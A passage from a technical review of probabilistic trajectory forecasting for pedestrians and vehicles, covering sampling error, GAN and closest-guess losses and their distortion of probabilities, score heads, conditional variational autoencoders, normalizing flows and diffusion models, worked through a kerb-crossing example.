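Many forecasters, including most of those for pedestrians, output a set of complete paths. Each path links a person's positions over time, so a planner can check it against the car's planned route and count how many paths collide. If the paths are independent draws from the forecaster's distribution, the proportion that collide estimates the collision probability.

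The estimate is rough when there are few samples. With 20 samples and a true crossing probability of 30%, the standard error is 10 percentage points. Rare futures may not appear at all. If a future has probability $p$, the chance that $K$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-p)^K$. For a future with a 5% probability and 20 samples, that is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. To have a 99% chance of sampling a future of probability $p$ at least once, $K$ must be at least $\ln 0.01/\ln(1-p)$.

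| Probability of the future | Chance that 20 samples all miss it | Samples for a 99% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | 13 |
| 5% | 36% | 90 |
| 1% | 82% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 4,603 |

The last row is the braking threshold from the kerb example. Twenty samples, the usual number in pedestrian research, are far too few to detect a risk of that size. Measuring the risk takes even more samples than detecting it. Estimating a 1% probability with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500.

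All of this assumes that the forecaster's distribution is correct. More samples won't reveal a crossing that the model never generates. Some forecasters push their samples apart to cover more possibilities, which makes a miss less likely, but the proportion of samples that cross then no longer estimates the probability of crossing.

Chai and colleagues also object on practical grounds that random sampling makes a safety-critical system hard to reproduce and analyse, because two runs on the same scene can give different forecasts.

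### Paths between the modes

Samples can also land where no real person would walk. Many generators draw random numbers from a single Gaussian and convert them smoothly into trajectories. If one input produces "stay" and another produces "cross", the inputs between them produce trajectories between the two. *Attentive Radiate Graph for Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Disconnected Manifolds* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) connects implausible forecasts with the fact that real futures can form separate groups with nothing between them.

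Xie and colleagues set out to remove "mixed-mode" trajectories of this kind. They worked with video from cameras on moving cars, using half a second of observation to forecast the next 1.5 seconds. Their forecaster estimates the probability of crossing from inputs including the pedestrian's position in the image, gaze and gestures, the car's motion and the surrounding scene. It has one Gaussian and one decoder for crossing and another pair for not crossing. During training, each example updates only the pair that matches its human label.

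To make a forecast, the program divides its samples between the two modes in proportion to the crossing probability. With 20 samples and a 5% chance of crossing, one sample crosses. Independent draws would miss the crossing 36% of the time. If the chance of crossing is below about 2.5%, rounding would leave no crossing samples, though the planner could still use the probability itself.

Xie and colleagues compared versions with and without separate modes on the PIE and JAAD datasets. They also added separate modes to two older forecasters, BiTraP and SGNet. The table gives the squared error of the pedestrian's final position in the image, in squared pixels, with 20 samples.

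| Forecaster and dataset | Single distribution | Separate modes |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, PIE | 96 | 92 |
| Xie and colleagues, JAAD | 448 | 401 |
| BiTraP, PIE | 261 | 252 |
| SGNet, PIE | 206 | 196 |

The gains are consistent but small. On PIE, the first row amounts to a drop from about 9.8 to 9.6 pixels. Removing gaze and gestures from the full model had a larger effect, raising the squared error from 92 to 107. The paper reports improvements on every measure, but SGNet's error for the whole bounding box at 1.5 seconds rose from 88 to 91.

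These scores don't show whether in-between paths disappeared, so the researchers designed a second test. They measured the distance from each forecast to the closest real path that another pedestrian took nearby in the same stretch of video. Their forecaster had an error of 35.62, compared with 37.39 for BiTraP and 36.75 for SGNet, a reduction of 3% to 5%.

This is weak evidence for separating the modes. The test compares whole forecasters with different inputs, so the gaze and gesture features may explain the difference. The researchers also dropped errors outside the interquartile range. If they did exactly that, they removed the worst quarter of the matches, where in-between paths would probably be. The clearest support is in the example images, where BiTraP's samples spread across the gap between the modes while the new forecaster's samples form two groups.

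Another limitation is that PIE and JAAD label an entire sequence as crossing or not crossing, so a "crossing" example may show 1.5 seconds in which the pedestrian hasn't started or has already finished. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that two modes don't cover everything a pedestrian might do.

### Motion written like text

A language model writes a sentence by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to traffic. Its vocabulary has 169 tokens, one for each combination of 13 possible values in two coordinates. Each token covers half a second, so an 8-second forecast is a series of 16 tokens. The token specifies how the movement changes, with a zero meaning "repeat the last step".

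The model gives a probability to each possible next token for each road user, given the scene $S$ and everybody's earlier tokens:

$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T\mid S)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N}p\!\left(a_t^n\mid A_{<t},\,S\right)$$

Here $a_t^n$ is the token of road user $n$ at step $t$, $A_t$ is the set of all tokens at that step, and $A_{<t}$ is the set of all tokens from earlier steps. This approach requires no anchors or predefined modes. An early token that starts a crossing makes later crossing tokens more likely, so different draws lead to different kinds of future.

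The result is a joint forecast. Two people approaching each other in a corridor may still step to the same side in the first half second, because the model chooses their tokens for that step independently. From the next step on, each choice depends on what the other person did. When Seff and colleagues turned off this dependence, the rate at which predicted road users overlapped rose from 2.9% to 4.0%. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that a later model, Trajeglish, chooses the tokens within a step one after another, so each depends on those already chosen.

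A planner can also fix the car's own tokens and sample how everyone else responds. In one example, the most likely forecast for a pedestrian changed from crossing to waiting once the car's turn was fixed. Giving the model the car's entire future at once improved its accuracy more than revealing it step by step, but it confused cause and effect. If a car is waiting behind another, a model given the waiting car's entire future could make driving forward look safe, because in recordings the car in front has usually moved first.

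Estimating probabilities with a token model requires running it many times. Seff and colleagues used up to eight copies of the network with 512 runs each, then grouped the 4,096 results into six weighted modes. A future with a 0.1% probability would appear about four times on average in that many samples, but the grouping can easily discard it. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained similar models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of driving. Accuracy and coverage improved as the number of samples rose from 8 to 1,024, though with diminishing returns, and beyond a certain point a larger model was a better use of the same computation.

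The model also can't calculate a step until it has chosen the previous one, which *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies as a drawback for real-time use. MotionLM's half-second steps keep the series short, and a program fills in the positions between them.

Researchers have since tried other vocabularies. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) cuts recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and groups similar ones, so each token is a typical piece of movement. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) replaces the fixed vocabulary with a list of continuous numbers for each piece, which avoids rounding. Instead of sampling, it produces a set number of paths, each with a probability, so its output is again a list of weighted modes.

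Others use actual language models. *AutoTraces* (2026) adds a special token for a point on the ground and a small network that converts it into coordinates. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Lee, Bae and Jeon, 2026) addresses a drawback of writing coordinates as ordinary text, which is that the usual training loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If the right answer is 4.2 metres, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability goes to 4.3 or 9.0.

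Lee and colleagues added a reward for being close, in squared distance, to both the recorded path and the forecasts of five conventional models. On ETH/UCY, the best-of-20 ADE fell from 0.22 to 0.20 metres, matching the best conventional forecasters in their comparison. Generating forecasts took 18.3 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, so a language-based forecaster needn't be slow. But a squared-distance reward favours averages, and only the other parts of the training preserve the spread. They also caution that the five models may disagree because several futures are possible, so rewarding consensus doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts.

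### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position a person could reach by a given time, assuming limits such as a top speed. The simplest version is a circle around the person, which needs no training data and almost no computation. If a car's planned path stays outside everybody's reachable set, the car cannot hit anyone as long as the limits hold.

If a pedestrian's top speed is assumed to be 3 metres per second, the circle has a radius of 9 metres after 3 seconds, enough to cover most streets from side to side. The woman at the kerb is 3.3 metres from the car's path, so her circle reaches it after 1.1 seconds. The circle is the same size whether her chance of crossing is 30% or one in a million. A car that avoided every such circle could hardly drive past an occupied pavement. Assuming a lower top speed makes the circle smaller, but then the guarantee no longer covers someone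 who runs.

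## Training when only one future was recorded

Each recording shows only the path a person took, so a training loss can compare the forecast only with that path. If the woman at the kerb stays on the pavement, the recording does not show that she had a 30% chance of crossing.

Each recording shows only one future, so the network has to learn the alternatives from other scenes. Suppose the recordings include 100 people who reached a similar spot at a similar speed, and 70 stayed while 30 crossed. If the network treats their pasts as alike, it will make the same forecast for all 100. If it predicts a single path and is trained on squared error, that forecast will be close to the average of their paths. The methods below aim to produce both kinds of path instead.

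All of them depend on which pasts the network treats as alike. If it groups people too broadly, someone on a shopping street gets the futures of someone crossing a campus. If it separates them too finely, each past has only its own recorded future, which the network can memorise. Memorisation is a serious danger because the standard pedestrian datasets are so small.

### How Social GAN works

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other. One generates examples and the other classifies examples as real or generated. Gupta and colleagues built their 2018 pedestrian forecaster, Social GAN, this way. It works in five steps:

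1. **Encoder.** An LSTM reads each person's eight observed positions. Everyone has their own hidden state, but the weights are the same for all.
2. **Pooling.** A small network combines the neighbours' states and relative positions into one list of numbers per person.
3. **Random input.** The program draws a list of random numbers, $z$, from a normal distribution and attaches it to the summary of the person and neighbours.
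4. **Decoder.** A second LSTM starts from this combined state and outputs the future positions one at a time. A different $z$ can lead to a different path from the same past.
5. **Discriminator.** Another LSTM reads a whole trajectory, past and future, and estimates the probability that the future is a recorded one.

With $G$ for the generator (steps 1 to 4) and $D$ for the discriminator, the adversarial part of the training is

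$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log D(X,Y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1-D(X,G(X,z))\right)\right]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it. The discriminator scores a path on whether it looks like the recorded ones, without comparing it to a "correct" future for the given past. A realistic crossing can therefore score well even if this woman stayed on the pavement.

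Gupta and colleagues also added a loss for the distance between the generated and recorded paths. With one random draw per scene, this loss discourages variety. If the loss is squared distance, the best forecast is the mean of the possible futures for every value of the random input $z$, so the network minimizes the loss by ignoring $z$. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice, where changing $z$ barely changed the path.

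Their remedy was to generate $K$ paths for each scene and count only the closest:

$$\mathcal{L}=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\lVert Y-\hat Y^{(k)}\rVert$$

The variety loss, called the closest-guess loss in this report, counts only the draw closest to the recorded path. Suppose one draw for the woman at the kerb stays on the pavement and another crosses. If the recorded path stays on the pavement, the loss ignores the crossing draw and doesn't pull it towards the pavement. When a similar pedestrian crosses in another recording, the loss counts the crossing draw instead.

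The table gives the average errors over the five ETH/UCY sets at 4.8 seconds.

| Forecaster | Paths scored | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 1 | 0.70 m | 1.52 m |
| Social GAN, one draw in training | 1 | 0.74 m | 1.54 m |
| Social GAN, one draw in training | Closest of 20 | 0.67 m | 1.41 m |
| Social GAN, 20 draws in training | Closest of 20 | 0.58 m | 1.18 m |

These figures are for the versions without pooling. Pooling raised the last ADE slightly, to 0.61 metres, though Gupta and colleagues found that it made the paths more socially plausible.

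The network is identical in the second and third rows, and the error falls by 0.07 metres because the score now uses the best of 20 attempts. Training with the closest-guess loss lowers the error by another 0.09 metres. This second drop shows that the 20 paths cover the recorded futures better, but it gives no evidence that they appear in the right proportions, because the loss directly minimises the score. On HOTEL, even the closest of Social GAN's 20 paths had an ADE of 0.72 metres, nearly twice that of the fitted straight line.

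A single draw from Social GAN was less accurate than the plain LSTM's forecast. Gupta and colleagues explain that each draw is one of several plausible futures and may not be the one that happened. In the kerb example, a forecaster that draws from the true 70/30 odds picks the wrong future 42% of the time and has an expected error of 2.5 metres, while one that always forecasts the pavement has an expected error of 1.8 metres. This effect can explain only part of Social GAN's lower accuracy, because its draws varied so little without the closest-guess loss.

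### What the closest-guess loss learns

Suppose the woman's two futures are exact points and the generator produces the pavement future with probability $a$ at each draw. The true probability is $p$. The closest-guess loss is zero unless all $K$ draws pick the wrong future, so its expected value is proportional to

$$p(1-a)^K+(1-p)\,a^K$$

For $K\ge 2$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{a}{1-a}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(K-1)}$$

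With one draw, it is best to always predict the likelier future. With two draws, the best $a$ equals the true probability, 70%. With three, it falls to 60%, and with 20, to 51%. When several draws are already on the pavement, another one there reduces the error very little, while a draw on the road prevents a large error if the person walks there.

Real futures scatter around such points. With enough draws to hit both groups nearly every time, the loss depends mostly on how densely the draws fill each group. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied this case. They prove that for a large number of draws $N$, the density that minimises the loss is approximately proportional to the square root of the true density:

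$$q(x)\propto\sqrt{p(x)}$$

The proof divides a line into narrow bins. If the generator has density $q(x)$ near a point, the closest of $N$ draws is typically a distance proportional to $1/(Nq(x))$ away. Averaged over the true density $p(x)$, the expected loss is therefore proportional to $\int p(x)/q(x)\,dx$. Minimising this while keeping the total probability at 1 gives $q(x)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(x)}$.

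Suppose two forks have the same width and shape but probabilities of 90% and 10%. The square roots of these probabilities are 0.949 and 0.316, a ratio of 3 to 1, so the generator learns 75% and 25%. Even perfect training will get the odds wrong, because the learned odds give a lower loss than the true ones. If the probability is spread evenly within each fork, the loss is proportional to $0.9/0.9+0.1/0.1=2$ with the true odds and to $0.9/0.75+0.1/0.25=1.6$ with the learned ones.

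Thiede and Brahma checked this theorem by training a small network, with 128 draws, to learn two-peaked distributions on a line. The learned distribution had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.128 from the true one, where zero means the two are identical. As the theorem predicts, squaring and rescaling the learned density reduced the divergence to 0.019.

### The square root in more than one dimension

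The proof covers only one dimension. Thiede and Brahma add that the result holds in any dimension if the expected distance to the closest draw shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. With plain distance, that happens only in one dimension.

In $n$ dimensions, the number of draws within a radius $r$ of a point is about $N q(x) V_n r^n$, where $V_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The closest draw lies roughly where that number reaches one, so its distance is proportional to $(Nq(x))^{-1/n}$. Minimising the expected distance then gives

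$$\min_q\int p(x)\,q(x)^{-1/n}\,dx\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q(x)\propto p(x)^{\,n/(n+1)}$$

The exponent is one half only when $n=1$. As the number of dimensions grows, it approaches 1 and the distortion disappears.

| Dimensions | Exponent | A 10% fork becomes | A 1% fork becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 25% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 19% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 10/11 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 24/25 | 11% | 1.2% |

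Quantization theory, which studies how to represent a distribution with a limited number of points, gives the same answer. *Quantizing Multiple Sources to a Common Cluster Center* (2020) cites the standard result that, with $N$ points in $n$ dimensions, error measured as distance to the power $r$ is proportional to $N^{-r/n}$. *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (2026) states Zador's theorem, by which the best-placed points have a density proportional to $p^{n/(n+r)}$, where $p$ is the density of the distribution. The exponent is $n/(n+1)$ for plain distance ($r=1$). For squared distance ($r=2$) it is $n/(n+2)$, which equals one half for a single position on the ground ($n=2$).

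*Optimal random quantisers* warns that these formulas, which describe very large $N$, are informative only when $N^{1/n}$ is large. A 12-step trajectory has 24 coordinates, so with 20 draws the value is 1.1, and raising it to 10 would take $10^{24}$ draws. The formulas are therefore weak evidence that the problem is negligible in 24 dimensions. Pedestrians' paths are also smooth, and over 4.8 seconds they probably differ mostly in speed and direction. If so, the table's two-dimensional row is a better guide than its last row, and a 1% chance of crossing could become more than 4%.

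An experiment by Thiede and Brahma appears to contradict the formula. They raised the density of a ten-dimensional normal distribution to different powers and looked for the power with the lowest closest-guess loss. The best powers were close to one half even for small $N$, whereas the limit should be 10/11.

That can't be right for the set-up described. Placing two draws at the centre gives an expected error of 3.1 units, while sampling both from the square-root density gives an expected error of at least 4.4 for the closer one. The best power to raise the density to for two draws is therefore far above one half. Even with 512 draws, a numerical estimate gives an error of about 1.9 for the true density and 2.2 for its square root.

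Their highway results fit the square root better. They trained a forecaster on 45 minutes of traffic with 100 draws per vehicle, then looked for the power that best corrected the forecast density. Over three time steps covering 4.8 seconds, the best power was 2.00, which is the power that undoes a square root. Three positions on a plane make six dimensions, for which the power should be only 7/6. One possible reason for the difference is that cars in a lane vary mainly in speed, so their futures are close to one-dimensional. The researchers also estimated the density by smoothing 1,000 samples, which adds spread, so part of the gain from sharpening may come from offsetting that spread rather than the effect of the loss.

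When applied to Social GAN's pedestrian forecasts on ZARA1, the correction improved the density for only the first two steps, or 0.8 seconds, and made it worse from the third step on. It also failed on harder pedestrian datasets. Thiede and Brahma think that too many recorded positions fell where Social GAN gave low probability. The correction sharpens the density by raising it to a power, which cannot move peaks that are in the wrong places.

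### Missing futures and stray paths

In mode collapse, the opposite failure, the generator produces only some of the possible futures, however many samples the program draws. In theory, adversarial training reaches its optimum when the generator matches the true distribution, but the generator may never reach that point.

Suppose the generator always keeps the woman on the pavement. The best discriminator gives a pavement path a $0.7/(0.7+1)=41\%$ probability of being real, because the generator produces such paths more often than people do. It gives a crossing a 100% probability. A generator that produced crossings would therefore score better on them, but training adjusts the generator using only the paths it does produce. Small changes to a pavement path won't turn it into a crossing if every path in between looks unrealistic.

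The closest-guess loss helps because a recorded crossing produces a large error until some draw moves towards the road. But training with it can get stuck. Thiede and Brahma found that starting with 128 draws consistently left the outer peaks of their toy distribution poorly covered. They got much better results by starting with few draws and gradually adding more.

A model can cover every plausible future and still produce paths that match none of them. The closest-guess loss depends only on the closest of 20 paths, so the other 19 can run through walls or stop in the middle of the road without penalty. The discriminator should discourage such paths, but a single generator that turns random numbers smoothly into trajectories will still produce some that fall between the modes, as Dendorfer, Elflein and Leal-Taixé point out in *MG-GAN* (2021).

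The network can make the transition between modes steep. Suppose $z$ is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, the lowest 70% of values lead to the pavement, and the prediction shifts from pavement to crossing over an interval of width 0.1. About 3.5% of samples then land between the two futures, and a set of 20 will contain at least one such sample about half the time.

Critics disagree about what Gupta and colleagues' loss achieves. In *Social-BiGAT*, Kosaraju, Sadeghian and colleagues (2019) argue that Social GAN learns one kind of behaviour with a large variance instead of several distinct kinds. They added a network that recovers the random input from the finished path, which pushes the generator to produce different paths for different inputs. The generator is still continuous, though, so some inputs can give paths that fall between the distinct kinds. Their forecaster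 had a best-of-20 ADE of 0.48 metres on ETH/UCY, but it also used scene images and a new way of representing neighbours, so the improvement over Social GAN can't all be attributed to the added network.

Dendorfer and colleagues instead used several generators, each with its own decoder. A separate network estimates how likely each generator is to suit the current scene. Another is trained to identify which generator produced a path, and this pushes the generators to specialise. Training alternates between updating the generators and updating the network that estimates their probabilities.

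They tested the parts on artificial junctions where they knew every possible future. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall within the true range of futures, and recall is the share of that range that the samples cover.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Several generators | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Several, with learned probabilities | 0.72 | 0.91 |
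| Several, with probabilities and specialisation | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Adding generators alone covered more futures but produced more stray paths. At a junction with two exits, a third generator has no plausible path left to produce, so the program needs to be able to switch it off, which the learned probabilities allow.

On the Forking Paths recordings, in which people steered several continuations of the same past, the full system had a precision of 0.71, compared with 0.55 for a single generator. Another forecaster, Trajectron++, had a precision of 0.38 but a much lower best-of-20 average displacement error (ADE), at 13 pixels compared with 22. So a forecaster can do well on best-of-20 ADE, the usual score, even when most of its paths go somewhere implausible.

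### Fixed guesses with probabilities

Many driving forecasters replace random draws with a fixed number of guesses, as in the lists of weighted modes described earlier. Training with the closest-guess loss then updates only the guess nearest to the recorded path. In *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators*, Letzelter, Perera and colleagues (2024) explain that, with squared error, each guess ends up at the mean of the outcomes that are closer to it than to any other guess. With two guesses, the model predicts one path along the pavement and one across the road for the woman at the kerb.

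These paths no longer show the 70/30 odds, so forecasters add a second output, often called a score head, that is trained to estimate how often each guess is the closest to the recorded path. In principle, this also corrects for guesses being spread in the wrong proportions. If training places 15 of 20 guesses on a branch people take 90% of the time and 5 on a branch they take 10% of the time, the head can give each of the 15 a probability of 6% and each of the 5 a probability of 2%, so the branches total 90% and 10%.

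A guess that starts too far away may never be the closest, in which case training never moves it. Letzelter and colleagues list two remedies from earlier work: updating the few closest guesses instead of one, or applying a small part of each update to all of them. Fitting a mixture by its full likelihood has a different problem, because its components often merge. When Letzelter and colleagues fitted 16 components to data from a single Gaussian, all the centres merged into one point. One Gaussian was the right answer there, but components also merged on data with more complicated shapes.

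Closest-guess training is still standard for driving. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines several forecasters that use it, including Waymo's Wayformer. These models typically produce 64 paths and then reduce them to five or six. The paper shows that the loss works much like k-means, which divides data into groups around their averages. When there are more guesses than real modes, the loss splits a mode into many pieces. *Compote* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, similarly shows that with a logarithmic loss, $M$ guesses can reduce the loss by at most $\log M$. They reach that limit only if each is the best guess equally often, which doesn't require one guess per kind of future.

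Splitting one future's probability among several guesses makes the individual probabilities misleading. Suppose 50 of 64 guesses go straight on at various speeds and evenly split a 70% probability, while the other 14 turn right and evenly split the remaining 30%. Each straight path has a probability of 1.4% and each right turn 2.1%. Although these probabilities are correct, choosing the five likeliest paths keeps only right turns and discards the likelier future, going straight on.

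Wu and colleagues tried three alternatives on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings: merging similar paths, retraining the score head, and training the network to produce only five paths from the start. The table gives the final error of the closest of Wayformer's five paths.

| Method | FDE, closest of five |
|---|---|
| Five likeliest of 64 | 8.3 m |
| Five likeliest of 64, after retraining the score head | 5.7 m |
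| 64 paths merged into five | 3.1 m |
| Five paths from the start | 3.0 m |

The retraining leaves the paths unchanged but shares the credit for each recorded future $Y$ among the guesses near it. Guess $k$, with probability $\pi_k$, gets the share

$$w_k=\frac{\pi_k\,p(Y\mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p(Y\mid j)}$$

where $p(Y\mid k)$ is the likelihood of the recorded path under that guess. Guesses in the middle of a mode then gain probability from their neighbours.

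On Waymo's recordings, the retrained head reduced Wayformer's error by only 6%. Merging paths cut the error from 11.0 to 5.0 metres, but the share of cases in which all five paths missed by too much rose from 70% to 76%. A merged path is an average, so it can avoid very large errors while being less likely to fall close to the recorded path. A planner that needs only the chance of a collision could skip the merging, if it has time to check all 64 paths, and add up the probabilities of those that enter its lane.

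Pedestrian forecasters also still use the closest-guess loss. *TSCA-Net* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a goal map like the one described earlier and uses no discriminator. Its best-of-20 ADE on ETH/UCY is 0.13 metres, compared with 0.58 metres for Social GAN.

The map has its own loss, which compares each pixel with a narrow peak at the person's recorded end point. This loss is lowest when each pixel equals the average of those peaks over all the recordings with a similar past. For the woman at the kerb, the map would have one peak on the pavement and another on the road, with heights in the ratio 70 to 30, so this loss preserves the odds. The program then picks 20 end points spread across the map's main modes and generates a path to each. Because it picks them for variety, a planner should take the probability of a crossing from the map, not from the share of the 20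 paths that cross.

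## Variational, diffusion and flow models

Social GAN can generate a path but can't give its probability, and the closest-guess loss that keeps its paths varied also distorts how often each kind appears. The generators that followed replace the discriminator with a loss based on likelihood or on removing noise. All of them can in principle learn the correct probabilities, but several recent versions bring back the closest-guess loss because it improves the usual score.

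### Conditional variational autoencoders

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) contains three networks. The prior network takes the observed past $x$ and outputs a distribution over a latent variable $z$, which selects the future. The decoder takes $x$ and $z$ and outputs a distribution over the future path $y$. The recognition network runs only during training, when the recorded future is available, and estimates which $z$ corresponds to that future. To make a forecast, the program draws $z$ from the prior and passes it to the decoder.

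The probability of a path is a sum over every value of the latent variable:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

If $z$ is continuous, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. Training therefore maximises a lower bound with two terms:

$$\log p(y\mid x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,y)}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid x)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the recognition network's output. The first term is high when the decoder, given a suitable $z$, assigns a high density to the recorded path. The second term subtracts the divergence between $q$ and the prior, which measures how much the choice of $z$ depends on the recorded future rather than on the past.

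Suppose $z$ has two values for the woman at the kerb, "stay" and "cross", and the recognition network always identifies the right one. If the prior gives the true odds of 70/30, the second term is $\ln(1/0.7)=0.36$ when she stays and $\ln(1/0.3)=1.20$ when she crosses, which averages 0.61. With a prior of 51/49, the odds that minimise the closest-guess loss with 20 draws, the average is 0.69. The variational loss is therefore lowest when the prior gives the true odds.

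A discrete latent variable gives the forecast a finite number of modes. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) gives $z$ 25 possible values, few enough that training can calculate the first term exactly instead of estimating it from samples. The forecast is a mixture of 25 weighted components, and a planner can list them all, including rare ones that 20 random samples would usually miss. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) uses the same design at road junctions, where a driver who meets a pedestrian may yield or speed up to pass first.

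However, the values of $z$ need not match behaviours that a person would name. Training may spread crossings over six values, or assign a rare crossing to the same value as a common turn. Listing the values would then not show the crossing as a separate option.

For pedestrians, the decoder in Trajectron++ outputs a Gaussian over velocity at each step and sums the velocities to get positions. This reduces the backward jumps that independent position errors cause. If the velocity error has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, each 0.4-second step adds an error of 0.12 metres, and the errors accumulate to 0.42 metres after 12 steps.

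Salzmann and colleagues also measured likelihood, which few pedestrian papers do. They drew 2,000 paths from each forecaster, smoothed them into a density, and averaged the negative logarithm of that density at the recorded positions, so lower scores are better. On ETH/UCY, Social GAN scored 5.80 and Trajectron++ scored −0.74, or −1.14 in a version trained on positions instead of velocities. The position-trained version had a slightly worse best-of-20 ADE, however, at 0.21 metres against 0.19 for the velocity-trained one.

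These displacement errors may be too low. *Leapfrog Diffusion Model for Stochastic Trajectory Prediction* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists an error of 0.30 metres for Trajectron++ on the same benchmark.

A CVAE typically loses modes through posterior collapse, in which the decoder ignores $z$. The recognition network and the prior then match exactly, the second term drops to zero, and the forecast is limited to what the decoder can express without $z$, often a single broad Gaussian. In the kerb example, separate Gaussians would be better overall, because they raise the first term by an average of 1.7, which outweighs the 0.61 penalty from the second. But early in training the decoder has not yet learned to use $z$, so ignoring it does not lower the first term. Salzmann and colleagues therefore start with a low weight on the second term and increase it gradually, and they add a term that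 rewards a strong statistical link between $z$ and the past.

A continuous $z$ drawn from one Gaussian also has the opposite fault. Like a GAN's random input, it can produce paths between the modes.

### A CVAE on robot data

In *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (May 2026), Liu and Olaverri-Monreal added a continuous latent variable to Social-STGCNN, a small forecaster that treats people as nodes in a graph. Their prior network uses the 8 observed positions, and their recognition network uses all 20. To discourage collapse, in which the decoder stops using the latent variable, they made the recognition network shallower than the prior network and added noise to the recognition network's output. An earlier design encoded everyone in the scene in one fixed-length latent vector, which the decoder learned not to use. The final design keeps a separate part of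 the latent variable for each person.

The researchers trained the model on the ETH/UCY recordings, then applied it without retraining to tracks that a mobile robot had recorded on a campus in Linz. These tracks are noisier and often shorter, and some people are hidden part of the time. The robot's own path was one of the model's inputs, but the robot did not use the forecasts to steer.

| Recordings | Social-STGCNN, ADE / FDE | With the latent variable, ADE / FDE |
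|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY average | 0.45 / 0.76 m | 0.45 / 0.60 m |
| Robot, Linz | 0.98 / 1.55 m | 1.01 / 1.29 m |

Only the best-of-20 final error improved. The average error did not change on ETH/UCY and rose slightly on the robot's data. A wider spread of guesses could produce this pattern without any better knowledge of where people are going. The paper describes its 20 guesses as draws from the predicted Gaussians. If the draws at different steps are independent, one lucky draw at the last step lowers the final error, but the average error covers 12 draws, so the luck mostly cancels. The paper's example shows a wider distribution than the baseline's. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal acknowledge that this score favours varied forecasts, and they leave likelihood and calibration to future work.

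The result also depends on the length of the latent variable. On the ETH set, the FDE was 0.93 metres with a length of 20, 1.10 metres with a length of 10 and 1.07 metres with a length of 30. ETH is also one of the five test sets, so using this comparison to choose the length may have made the ETH result look better than it should.

The woman at the kerb is an exception to Liu and Olaverri-Monreal's argument that the final position often matters most for checking collisions. If she crosses, she is in the car's path after about 3 seconds, but by 4.8 seconds she is 6.7 metres from the kerb, well beyond that path.

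### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns a random vector $z$ from a standard normal distribution into a path $y$. Each path comes from exactly one $z$, so its density has an exact formula:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log \mathcal N(z;\,0,I)-\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f(z,x)}{\partial z}\right|,\qquad z=f^{-1}(y,x)$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $z$. Where $f$ stretches space a lot, samples are spread thinly and the density is low. Training maximises this likelihood directly, without a bound or a discriminator. A flow is unlikely to drop a mode that appears in the training data, because giving almost no density to a recorded crossing makes the loss very large.

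Normalizing flows restrict the network's design. Every layer must be invertible and have a Jacobian determinant that is quick to compute, and $z$ must have as many numbers as the path, which is 24 for a 12-step forecast.

Gaps between modes are also difficult for a flow. After 3 seconds, the woman is around 0 metres from the kerb if she stays and 4.2 if she crosses, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each case. For this distance alone, the flow is a rising curve from $z$ to distance, and its slope is the normal density at $z$ divided by the density of the distance. At the peak for staying on the pavement, the slope is 0.37/0.56, or about 0.7 metres per unit of $z$. Halfway between the two futures, it is 0.35/0.00012, or roughly 2,900. A network that can't change its slope so abruptly will put too many samples in the gap.

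A flow can also be part of another model. Mao and colleagues cite a 2019 forecaster by Bhattacharyya and colleagues in which a flow replaces the Gaussian prior of a CVAE, so the latent variable's distribution can have several peaks.

### Diffusion

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from paths. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Trajectory Prediction via Motion Indeterminacy Diffusion*, introduced the method to pedestrian forecasting. Training takes a recorded future $y_0$, picks a noise level $k$ from 1 to 100, and mixes in random numbers $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution:

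$$y_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\;y_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\;\epsilon$$

The value of $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 at the first level to nearly 0 at the last, where almost none of the path is left. Suppose the woman crosses and $\bar\alpha_k=0.64$, so the path is multiplied by 0.8 and the noise by 0.6. The first three positions change as follows.

| Time | Recorded position | Noise $\epsilon$ | Noised position |
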